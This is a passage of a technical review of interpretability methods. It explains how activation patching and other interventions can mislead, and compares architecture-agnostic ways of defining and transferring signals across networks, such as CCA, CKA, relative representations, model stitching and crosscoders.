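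## When does an intervention give a misleading answer?

An intervention can give a false positive or a false negative. In a false positive, editing a signal changes the model's behaviour although the model doesn't normally use that signal. In a false negative, the edit doesn't change the behaviour although the model does use the signal, or the edit seems to remove information that is still there.

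### A patch that works through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a false positive that can arise from patching a single direction. Suppose a network judges film reviews, and one of its components has two units. The first unit is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second unit, and a higher value would make the verdict more favourable, but its value is 0 for every review. The component therefore contributes nothing to the verdict, which reaches the output by another route.

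Patching either unit from a favourable review into an unfavourable one has no effect. The output ignores the first unit, and the second has the same value in both reviews. But a researcher could also patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, using the formula

h′ = h_recipient + (v·h_donor − v·h_recipient)v

The donor is (1, 0) and the recipient is (−1, 0), so the bracket equals √2 and

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

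The second unit is now 1, which makes the answer more favourable. The reviews differ in the first unit, and patching along the diagonal turned that difference into a change in the second unit, which influences the output. The diagonal therefore appears to represent the verdict, even though the network doesn't use this route for any real review.

Many changes to a transformer's activations have no effect on what it computes next. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, a feed-forward block computes 3,072 activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 numbers. The activations can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the result.

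Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a task where GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something to somebody, and has to supply "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that block and another in the residual stream after it, each to switch the model to the wrong name as effectively as possible when patched. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

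| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part those weights ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside the block removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that does not affect the output of later weights was removed. The same test only slightly reduced the effect of patching the residual-stream direction.

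### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method for training directions, which several of them had developed. They argue that the test in the table can also reject good directions. Their example, a small network from the original paper, turns an input x into three units, h = (x, 0, x), and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. But the part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the effect.

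The figure is low because the vector was used at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally involves rescaling the vector to length 1 first, which brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the result worse, but it doesn't. The misleading diagonal direction also gives 5, because the weights to a single output define only one direction that affects it. So the test doesn't reject the good direction, but it can't distinguish it from the misleading one in this network.

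A more fundamental objection is that whether a direction counts as real or illusory can depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network, where rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as the feed-forward block and the residual stream.

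Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the feed-forward direction switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Removing half of a preference can also mean little, since a model whose probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost half of its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component matters if patching it reliably removes half of a large preference.

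The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, patches in the residual stream gave the predicted answer 70% of the time, and patches in the feed-forward block did so 4% of the time. The −8% from patching the whole block is probably the most useful number for a claim about what the model normally does, because that patch uses only activations that the block produced for a real sentence. This result is no evidence that the block carries the position of the name.

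### Edits outside the usual range

The activation (0, 1) in the first example never occurs for a real review. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions often produce activations that real inputs don't. Suppose a class of inputs produces activations that fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates between enough pairs of points will produce a point outside the region filled by real activations, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

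Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods move activations from natural ones: adding the difference between class means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace. With each method, the edited activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. Some published experiments make much larger edits, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

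Leaving the usual range doesn't always matter. If later layers ignore the unusual part, or respond only to the sign of a value that has changed in size, the output is the same as it would have been. The danger is that an unusual activation switches on something that is silent for every real input. Grant and colleagues construct a case with these natural activations:

| Class | First example | Second example |
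|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The next layer has three ReLU units, and the network answers A if any of them is active. The third computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never above zero for these four activations, so only the first two units affect the answers on them. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 while the other two stay at zero. The answer changes from B to A, as the researcher hoped, but through a unit that is inactive on the real examples of A.

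The same edit can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context value that later layers use. A context value of 0.8 doesn't change the answer for any natural activation, but it causes the edited activation to be classified as the third class. A researcher who tested the edit only at a context value of 0 would see nothing wrong.

One remedy is to move each edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In this example, that stops the switch to A, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the unusual activation caused the switch. But it also stops the switch for the second B example, where the edit had worked through the first unit, as a real A does. Both edited activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the average of the two A examples, but the network doesn't classify that average as an A. A more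 direct check here is to list the units that only edited activations switch on.

Another remedy is to train the intervention to keep edited activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between an edited activation and the average of natural activations that share the intended property. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this distance without making the intervention less accurate. In simulated data, interventions with less divergence were also more accurate on classes left out of training, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. A shorter distance makes hidden routes less likely but can't rule them out.

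### Redundant copies and compensation

False negatives often occur because networks store the same information more than once. Suppose a network answers "yes" when either of two units is positive, and the two always agree. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both changes every "yes" to "no". Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since a hundred components have 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets.

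Later layers can also compensate for a removal. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found components in large language models that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher removes another component. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and removing it makes a later component add 2.5 instead of 0. The score falls by only 0.5, which understates the first component's contribution. If the researcher holds the later component at its original value, the score falls by the full 3.

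Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.5 figure is the drop to expect if someone removes the component from a working model, while the 3 figure is the component's contribution when the model runs without intervention.

### A silent output and a surviving feature

Removal can also appear more thorough than it is. A nonlinear probe may still detect information that a linear one can't, as with the erasure of gender from word vectors. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied the same problem in small networks where they knew every feature. Each network compresses 16 features into 4 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs. Two of the features, A and B, push the hidden units in exactly opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues trained the networks to stop reconstructing B while still reconstructing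 the others.

In the first test, the weights that produce the hidden units were kept fixed. Across 100 networks, the suppressed output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it at an average AUC of 0.505. Restoring only the bias of B's output unit to its value before suppression raised the average AUC to 0.815. B still increased the sum inside the output unit, but training had lowered the bias so far that the sum stayed below zero, so ReLU turned it into 0. The recovery was only partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs with B.

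An output that rises again isn't enough to show recovery. Samanta and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which made the output nonzero again but gave an AUC of 0.159. The sum was further below zero for A alone than for B alone, so the new output responded more strongly to A, the wrong feature. A test that used only inputs containing B would have missed this.

With fixed weights, B had to remain in the hidden units. When Samanta and colleagues let those weights train, restoring the bias no longer helped, and the AUC of a linear probe on the hidden units fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The hidden units still carried some information about B, although both results suggest that the network had deleted it. A nonlinear probe made of decision trees had an AUC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the hidden units lowered that probe's AUC to 0.502, so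 the remaining information was faint and easy to disturb.

B also weakened without any training to suppress it. Samanta and colleagues took networks with a suppressed B output and trained them only on the other 15 outputs. The length of B's vector of weights into the hidden units fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, but it stayed at 0.2 when they kept B at zero in the training inputs. B was independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared hidden units only added noise to the reconstruction of those features, and training reduced that noise.

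In these tiny networks with artificial features, a probe can still read information even when the output is silent, a repair has failed and a linear probe performs at chance. Restoring the bias requires a saved copy of the earlier network. These results don't show that language models behave the same way after training to forget something.

### Changing the target and leaving the rest alone

A stronger edit removes more of the target property but may damage others. Removing B's direction from the hidden units of these networks lowered the AUC for B to 0.499 but raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, the minimal linear edit described earlier, raised that error to 0.044. With A and B on the same axis, no linear edit can remove one and spare the other. If the cosine of the angle between their directions were ρ = 0.9, a linear edit could do this, but it would have to stretch some activations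 by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3, taking them further from their usual range.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure the two sides of this trade-off with separate probes. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target property to its intended value. Selectivity is how well it preserves another property (not to be confused with a probe's selectivity on control tasks). If p is a probe's distribution over the possible values and d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, then

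completeness = 1 − d(p_target after, intended value)

selectivity = 1 − d(p_other after, p_other before) / largest possible d

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, and a probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If a probe for an unrelated two-valued property moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), the distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is then 0.55. This is below their ordinary average of 0.65 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower score. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but if its completeness is 0.02, its reliability is only 0.04.

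Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used these measures to compare four methods on Wikipedia sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. The other property was the number of a distracting noun, such as "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets". Three of the methods first train a probe. AlterRep pushes the activation across the boundary of linear classifiers, while FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of a probe, in one step or in many. The fourth is their own method, HDMI, which needs no probe to make its edit. It moves the activation in the direction that most increases

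margin = score of the intended word − score of the original word

where the two scores are the model's own, for example for "are" and "is".

| Method | Llama 3 8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
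| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The trade-off is clearest in Pythia-70M, where AlterRep changed the target almost completely but disturbed the other property, and FGSM did the reverse. In Llama, FGSM did badly on both. The PGD figures for Pythia are uncertain because another table in the paper gives the Llama figures in their place. When Khorasani and colleagues raised the intended word's score without subtracting the original word's score, completeness in Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74 and selectivity barely changed. HDMI wasn't always best. On one set of sentences with displaced phrases, its reliability in Llama was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

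High reliability in HDMI is weak evidence that a model uses a property. The method chooses its edit to make "are" more likely than "is", so we should expect the verb to change whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number to choose it. Khorasani and colleagues score the edited activations with probes instead of the model's output. But they trained those probes only on natural activations, and HDMI can move an activation far from these, so the probes' readings are less certain than usual.

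### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions seem to offer better protection against false positives, because the network has to match an algorithm's predictions over many swaps. The protection depends on how the researcher looks for the algorithm's variables. The version described earlier allows only a rotation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the researcher may use any reversible map, however complicated. They prove that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm for a task, under five assumptions:

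1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

In outline, the second assumption lets a flexible map recover the exact input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. Swapping a variable between two inputs usually creates a combination of values that no real input produces. The map can send this combination to any activation that gives the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map itself can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

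Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. One experiment used the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm that determines the order of the names before choosing one. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they violate its fifth assumption, so the evidence for them is experimental.

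The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find it from a limited number of examples or that a trained map will work on new ones. In a simpler task, about whether pairs of inputs are equal, accuracy for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps. Linear maps can still be informative. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the name task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of a linear map instead rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, so the linear result reflects something the model learned.

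This is a good practical reason to restrict the maps, but restricting them also assumes something about how networks store information. Networks seem to encode some properties nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and earlier debates about probes didn't settle the question either. A researcher can at least choose the family of maps before seeing the results and report accuracy at several levels of flexibility.

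### A check for each failure

No single control catches all of these errors, and each check has a weakness of its own.

| Failure | Check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The patch uses a normally inactive direction | Patch the whole component, then only the part of the direction that later weights read | Opposing effects inside a component can cancel when the researcher patches all of it |
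| The edit leaves the usual range | Measure the distance from natural activations, list newly active units and vary the context | Nobody can test every context |
| Other copies hide the effect | Remove the likely copies together | The number of combinations grows exponentially |
| Later layers compensate | Hold later components at their original values | This combines activations that don't normally occur together |
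| Information survives the removal | Train a nonlinear probe on the edited activations | The probe may find traces that the model can't use |
| The edit damages other properties | Probe those properties before and after | This covers only the properties that somebody chose to test |
| The alignment map does the work | Fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, and test it on new inputs | A flexible map may fit both networks perfectly, which leaves the question open |

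## How can a signal be defined without relying on one architecture?

A probe's weights are meaningful only in the network that supplied its training activations. If another network has a different number of units, the weighted sum isn't defined. Even if the widths match, unit 12 in one network needn't correspond to unit 12 in the other, because networks that start from different random weights encode the same information in different units. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example in which two networks learned the same elliptical boundary, each with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden unit divides the plane along a straight line, and the lines for units with the same number differed in position and orientation.

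Scales also differ between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied language models from three families. Among texts with the same label, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A threshold or steering strength chosen for one of these models would be useless in the other.

To compare networks with different designs, researchers need an architecture-agnostic encoding, a description of internal states that they can compute in the same way for every network. Every such encoding ignores some differences between networks, and the main difficulty is choosing which ones to ignore.

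### Which differences should a measure ignore?

Let X be a matrix of activations, with a row for each example and a column for each unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, surveyed similarity measures and classified them by the changes to X that leave them the same. Four kinds of change matter most here:

- A permutation reorders the units, X → XP.
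- A rotation turns the axes and may also reflect them, X → XQ with QᵀQ = I.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, X → aX.
- An invertible linear map may stretch some directions more than others, provided that another map can undo it, X → XA.

A permutation is a rotation in this broad sense, and all of these changes are invertible linear maps. The table shows whether each measure keeps its value.

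| Measure | Permutation | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit 12 | No | No | No | No |
| Mutual information between the first and last halves of a layer | No | No | Yes | No |
| How neatly the units form clusters (neuron-graph modularity) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distance between two networks' activations after the best rotation (Procrustes distance) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
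| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosines to anchor examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best AUC that any linear probe can reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CCA, one of the measures at the bottom of the table, finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map A to a layer's activations doesn't change the result. There is a good argument that it shouldn't, because changing the next layer's weights from W to A⁻¹W leaves the network's output the same, as with rotations of the residual stream.

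### Why more invariance isn't always better

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this much invariance can make a measure useless. Let s(X, Z) be any measure that stays the same when an invertible linear map acts on X. Suppose X and Y have the same width and both have rank n, the number of examples, which means that no example's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then, for every Z,

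s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

The rows of X are linearly independent, and so are the rows of Y, so XA = Y for some invertible matrix A. By assumption, s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z), so s(Y, Z) = s(X, Z), which proves the result. An example with two networks of three units each, run on three film reviews, illustrates the problem.

| Review | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
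| C | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0.1, 0) |

Network 1 represents A and B almost identically, while Network 2 does so for A and C. An invertible map turns one column into the other, largely by magnifying the small difference of 0.1, so a fully invariant measure cannot distinguish the two networks. The same problem arises whenever both networks' activations on n examples have rank n. A layer with thousands of units will often reach this rank on a few hundred examples, even if the network is untrained. If the researcher first subtracts each unit's mean, a rank of n − 1 is enough to cause the problem.

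The theorem does not apply when there are more examples than units, but Kornblith and colleagues have a second objection. Networks trained from different random weights tend to share the directions in which activations vary most, and a fully invariant measure gives these directions no more weight than those in which activations vary least. Invertible maps can also change a network's behaviour. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step. The argument about W and A⁻¹W holds only if the next layer's weights compensate for the map.

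The best AUC a linear probe can reach belongs to the same invariant class, so it is just as uninformative when measured on the training examples, as it was in Vera's experiments. Testing on new examples solves this problem for probes.

### Comparing examples instead of units

Kornblith and colleagues' alternative avoids matching units altogether. Both networks process the same n examples, and the researcher measures how similar each network makes every pair of examples. This gives two n × n matrices, which are comparable whatever the widths of the networks. With X and Y as the activations after subtracting each unit's mean, the matrices are

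K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

and centred kernel alignment is the cosine between them, treated as two long lists of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 when the matrices are proportional. It is 0.26 for the two networks in the table of reviews, because the pattern of similarity among the reviews differs between them.

Kornblith and colleagues tested this on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%, while two versions of CCA did no better than guessing, at 1.4% and 10.6%. In transformers, however, all of the measures did reasonably well, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA.

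CKA is a weak test of a latent signal because it compares whole layers and gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose each of two networks has one direction with variance 100 and another with variance 1, and the signal is in the weaker one. If the strong directions match perfectly and the weak ones are unrelated, CKA is 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999, so the networks look nearly identical even though they don't share the signal.

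CKA can also detect a difference between layers that has no effect on the output. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same, but quadruples that unit's contribution to K. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes this effect and constructs hidden layers that are related by an invertible map and produce identical outputs in the next layer, but have different similarity matrices.

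A measure that can be applied to any architecture may still give results that depend on the architecture. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both CKA and a variant of CCA grouped recurrent networks by architecture on each of three tasks. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) treats the ability to separate architectures as a strength in a measure. This sensitivity is a drawback for anyone testing whether a signal is general. The 2025 paper also notes that different measures can lead to different conclusions about which systems are alike.

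### Describing each example by its similarity to anchors

CKA produces one number for a pair of networks, whereas a latent signal needs a value for each example. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, keep the idea of comparing examples but give each one its own description. The researcher picks k examples as anchors, runs them through the network, and replaces every activation vector h with its cosines to the anchors' vectors:

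r = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, aₖ))

For h = (3, 4) and anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the length of h is 5 and r = (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8). Other changes to the space give these results:

| Change to the whole space | h | Anchors | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Stretch the first axis by 2 | (6, 4) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.83, 0.55) |
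| Add (1, 1) to everything | (4, 5) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (0.91, 0.98) |

Rotating the activations has no effect, but stretching or shifting them does. Subtracting the mean activation first removes the effect of shifts. Stretching has no such simple fix, so the method assumes that retraining a network changes its activations only in ways that preserve angles.

The description has k entries in any network, and each entry refers to an example that every network can process. A researcher can therefore train a probe on r in one network and apply the same weights to r in another. Anchors can differ between networks as long as they correspond. Moschella and colleagues, for example, used translated reviews as matching pairs of anchors to compare networks that process different languages.

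They tested the assumption about angles on two published sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 shared words and 300 random anchors. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01 in their original coordinates and 0.86 as relative representations. The 0.86 alone isn't conclusive, because relative representations of unrelated words might also be similar. Ranking each word's nearest neighbours in the other set gives better evidence. The word itself was nearly always at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other (1 would mean it always ranked first).

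This encoding loses some signals. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with any given anchor, so any signal carried by the length of an activation vector disappears. Using too few anchors, or anchors from only some classes, can also lose directions. Failure to find a signal in r may therefore be due to the choice of anchors.

### Learning a map from one model to another

Another approach is to leave each model in its own coordinates and learn a translation between them. The usual choice is an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant:

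h_B ≈ Mh_A + b

The researcher runs both models on the same texts and fits M and b by regression. The models can have different widths, and the map can stretch as well as rotate.

Probes and steering vectors need different treatment. A steering vector v is a displacement, so it goes through the forward map and becomes Mv. To apply model A's probe w to model B, however, the researcher needs a map N in the other direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

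w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

so the carried probe is Nᵀw. If the only difference between two models is that B's first unit is twice as large as A's, the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) and the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). Carrying the probe by the wrong rule would give it the weights (2, 1), and it would then compute 4h₁ + h₂ in terms of A's units instead of h₁ + h₂. When the map is a pure rotation, the two rules agree.

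The map may also lose information. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps in both directions between models of different sizes, penalizing round trips that didn't return to the starting point. To test a map, they ran the first layers of one model, translated the activations, and ran the later layers of the other. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B this way gave a prediction error of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone and 2.36 for the larger. Yet mapping the smaller model's activations to the larger model and back raised the smaller model's error by less than 1%. The translation had kept nearly all the information the smaller model uses, but apparently not in a form the larger one could use well.

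These were related models trained on the same data. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between models from different families, using 12,800 neutral texts and another 3,200 to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on unseen neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that the probes were meant for. A probe carried to another model may therefore fail because of the map rather than the target model.

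A map can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues found with interchange interventions that a sufficiently complicated map can itself supply the computation that the researcher hopes to find in the network. One safeguard is to fit the map without labels for the property, so that the fit cannot favour the desired answer. Another is to restrict the map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) allows only a rotation, generalised for models of different widths, fits it on one set of concepts, and tests it on others that share no word stems with the first.

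### Training one dictionary on several models

Maps carry over signals that somebody has already defined in one model. A dictionary trained on several models at once defines the signals in all of them together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the sparse autoencoder in this way. For two models, a crosscoder computes one list of features from both sets of activations, then uses it to reconstruct each:

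f = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + e)

h_A ≈ D_A f + c_A and h_B ≈ D_B f + c_B

Training minimises the two squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Feature i has one activation, fᵢ, but a separate direction in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. The two directions count as the same feature because they are active on the same inputs, even if they don't resemble each other.

Defining a signal by the inputs that activate it is sensible when models have no common coordinates, but signals active on the same inputs may still do different jobs. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand had directions that were weakly or even negatively correlated, and the researchers suspect that these features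 represent concepts the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. They describe the results as preliminary.

A crosscoder's fᵢ also isn't a separate measurement in each model, because both models contribute to it. If h_A alone makes the feature active, the formula still assigns that activation to the pair. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this by giving each model an encoder that can produce the whole feature list without the others:

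f = encoderᵢ(hᵢ) and hⱼ ≈ Dⱼf for every model j

A researcher can then compute the same feature from one model at a time and check whether the values agree.

Whether a feature looks shared depends partly on how the researcher trained the dictionary. One common score is the relative size of its two directions,

R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

which is 1 for a feature found only in model A and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to line up the tokens before training. Since one feature that helps to reconstruct both models is worth more than one that helps with only one, training favours shared features. Even the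 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89.

To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and fixed the other model's directions for those features at zero. On synthetic data, where they knew which concepts were shared, this design found more of the exclusive concepts but usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a learned gate to assign each feature to a shared dictionary or to the models' private ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to be active on many unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. Finding a signal in the exclusive part of a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

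### Encoders that see only behaviour

All the methods so far need access to the models' activations. An encoder of behaviour needs only a record of what a system did, such as its text or its moves on a grid. The same encoder can process records from any agent, including one whose internals are secret, so the signal doesn't depend on the agent's architecture, though it can still depend on the encoder's width, unit order and random seed.

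The cost is that the signal no longer gives direct access to the agent's internal states. If E is the encoder and g the calculation, the signal is

signal = g(E(record))

Two agents that produce the same record get the same value, whatever happens inside them. For example, two networks both receive x₁ and x₂ and output their sum. One has hidden units (x₁ + x₂, 0), and the other has (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) but doesn't use the second unit in its output. A probe can recover x₁ exactly from the second network by averaging its two units, but no probe can do so from the first. Because their outputs match on every input, no choice of E or g can distinguish the two networks.

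The same gap exists in networks that learn their weights. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, whose possible solutions they could work out exactly, and found that networks can have the same function with different representations, or similar representations with different functions. Neither good performance on new examples nor robustness to noisy inputs narrowed down the representation, but robustness to noise in the weights did. Knowing more about how a network was trained might therefore justify a stronger inference from its behaviour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry, because networks that preserve what one task requires may still differ in which other information they discard.

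Records can still be indirect evidence. If two agents face the same situations and act differently more often than chance would explain, something about the agents must differ. The record alone doesn't establish whether they differ in their goals, their skills or how randomly they choose actions.

Intervening on the encoder, for example by setting one of its units to zero, shows what the encoder's output depends on. It can't show whether the agent uses the property, because the agent's behaviour is already recorded and cannot change. To test that, a researcher has to intervene on the agent or its surroundings and collect new records.

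### Three tests of transfer

People may say that a signal "transfers" after any of three quite different tests.

| Test | What the researcher keeps the same | What changes | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a probe on each model | The labelled examples and the training procedure | The model and the probe's weights | The property is readable in each model |
| Carry a fixed probe through a map | The examples and the original probe | The model, with a map to translate the probe | The map links the directions that carry the property |
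| Compute one statistic in several encoders | The formula and the inputs or records | The encoder | The result isn't peculiar to one encoder |

Retraining the probe on each model is the easiest test to pass, because the probe may find a different cue each time. One network might separate lies from honest answers by the content of the statement and another by its length, and both probes could have an AUC of 0.95. Retraining also requires labels for every model.

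A carried probe cannot adapt to the new model's labels, so it tests a more specific claim. Its score is hard to interpret without a retrained probe for comparison. Sadeghi and Becker measure how much of the target model's own performance survives:

share kept = (AUC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUC of target's own probe − 0.5)

If the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.9 and the carried probe has 0.8, they score 0.4 and 0.3 above chance, so the share is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. In their experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, it was 81% to 91%. If the target's own probe were also at chance, the carried probe's failure would not show whether the map works. Chen and colleagues combined the two tests. They carried dictionary features to a second model, then either reused the old probe on those features or trained a new one. Only the reused probe tests whether the original rule carries over, because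 the new probe uses labels from the second model.

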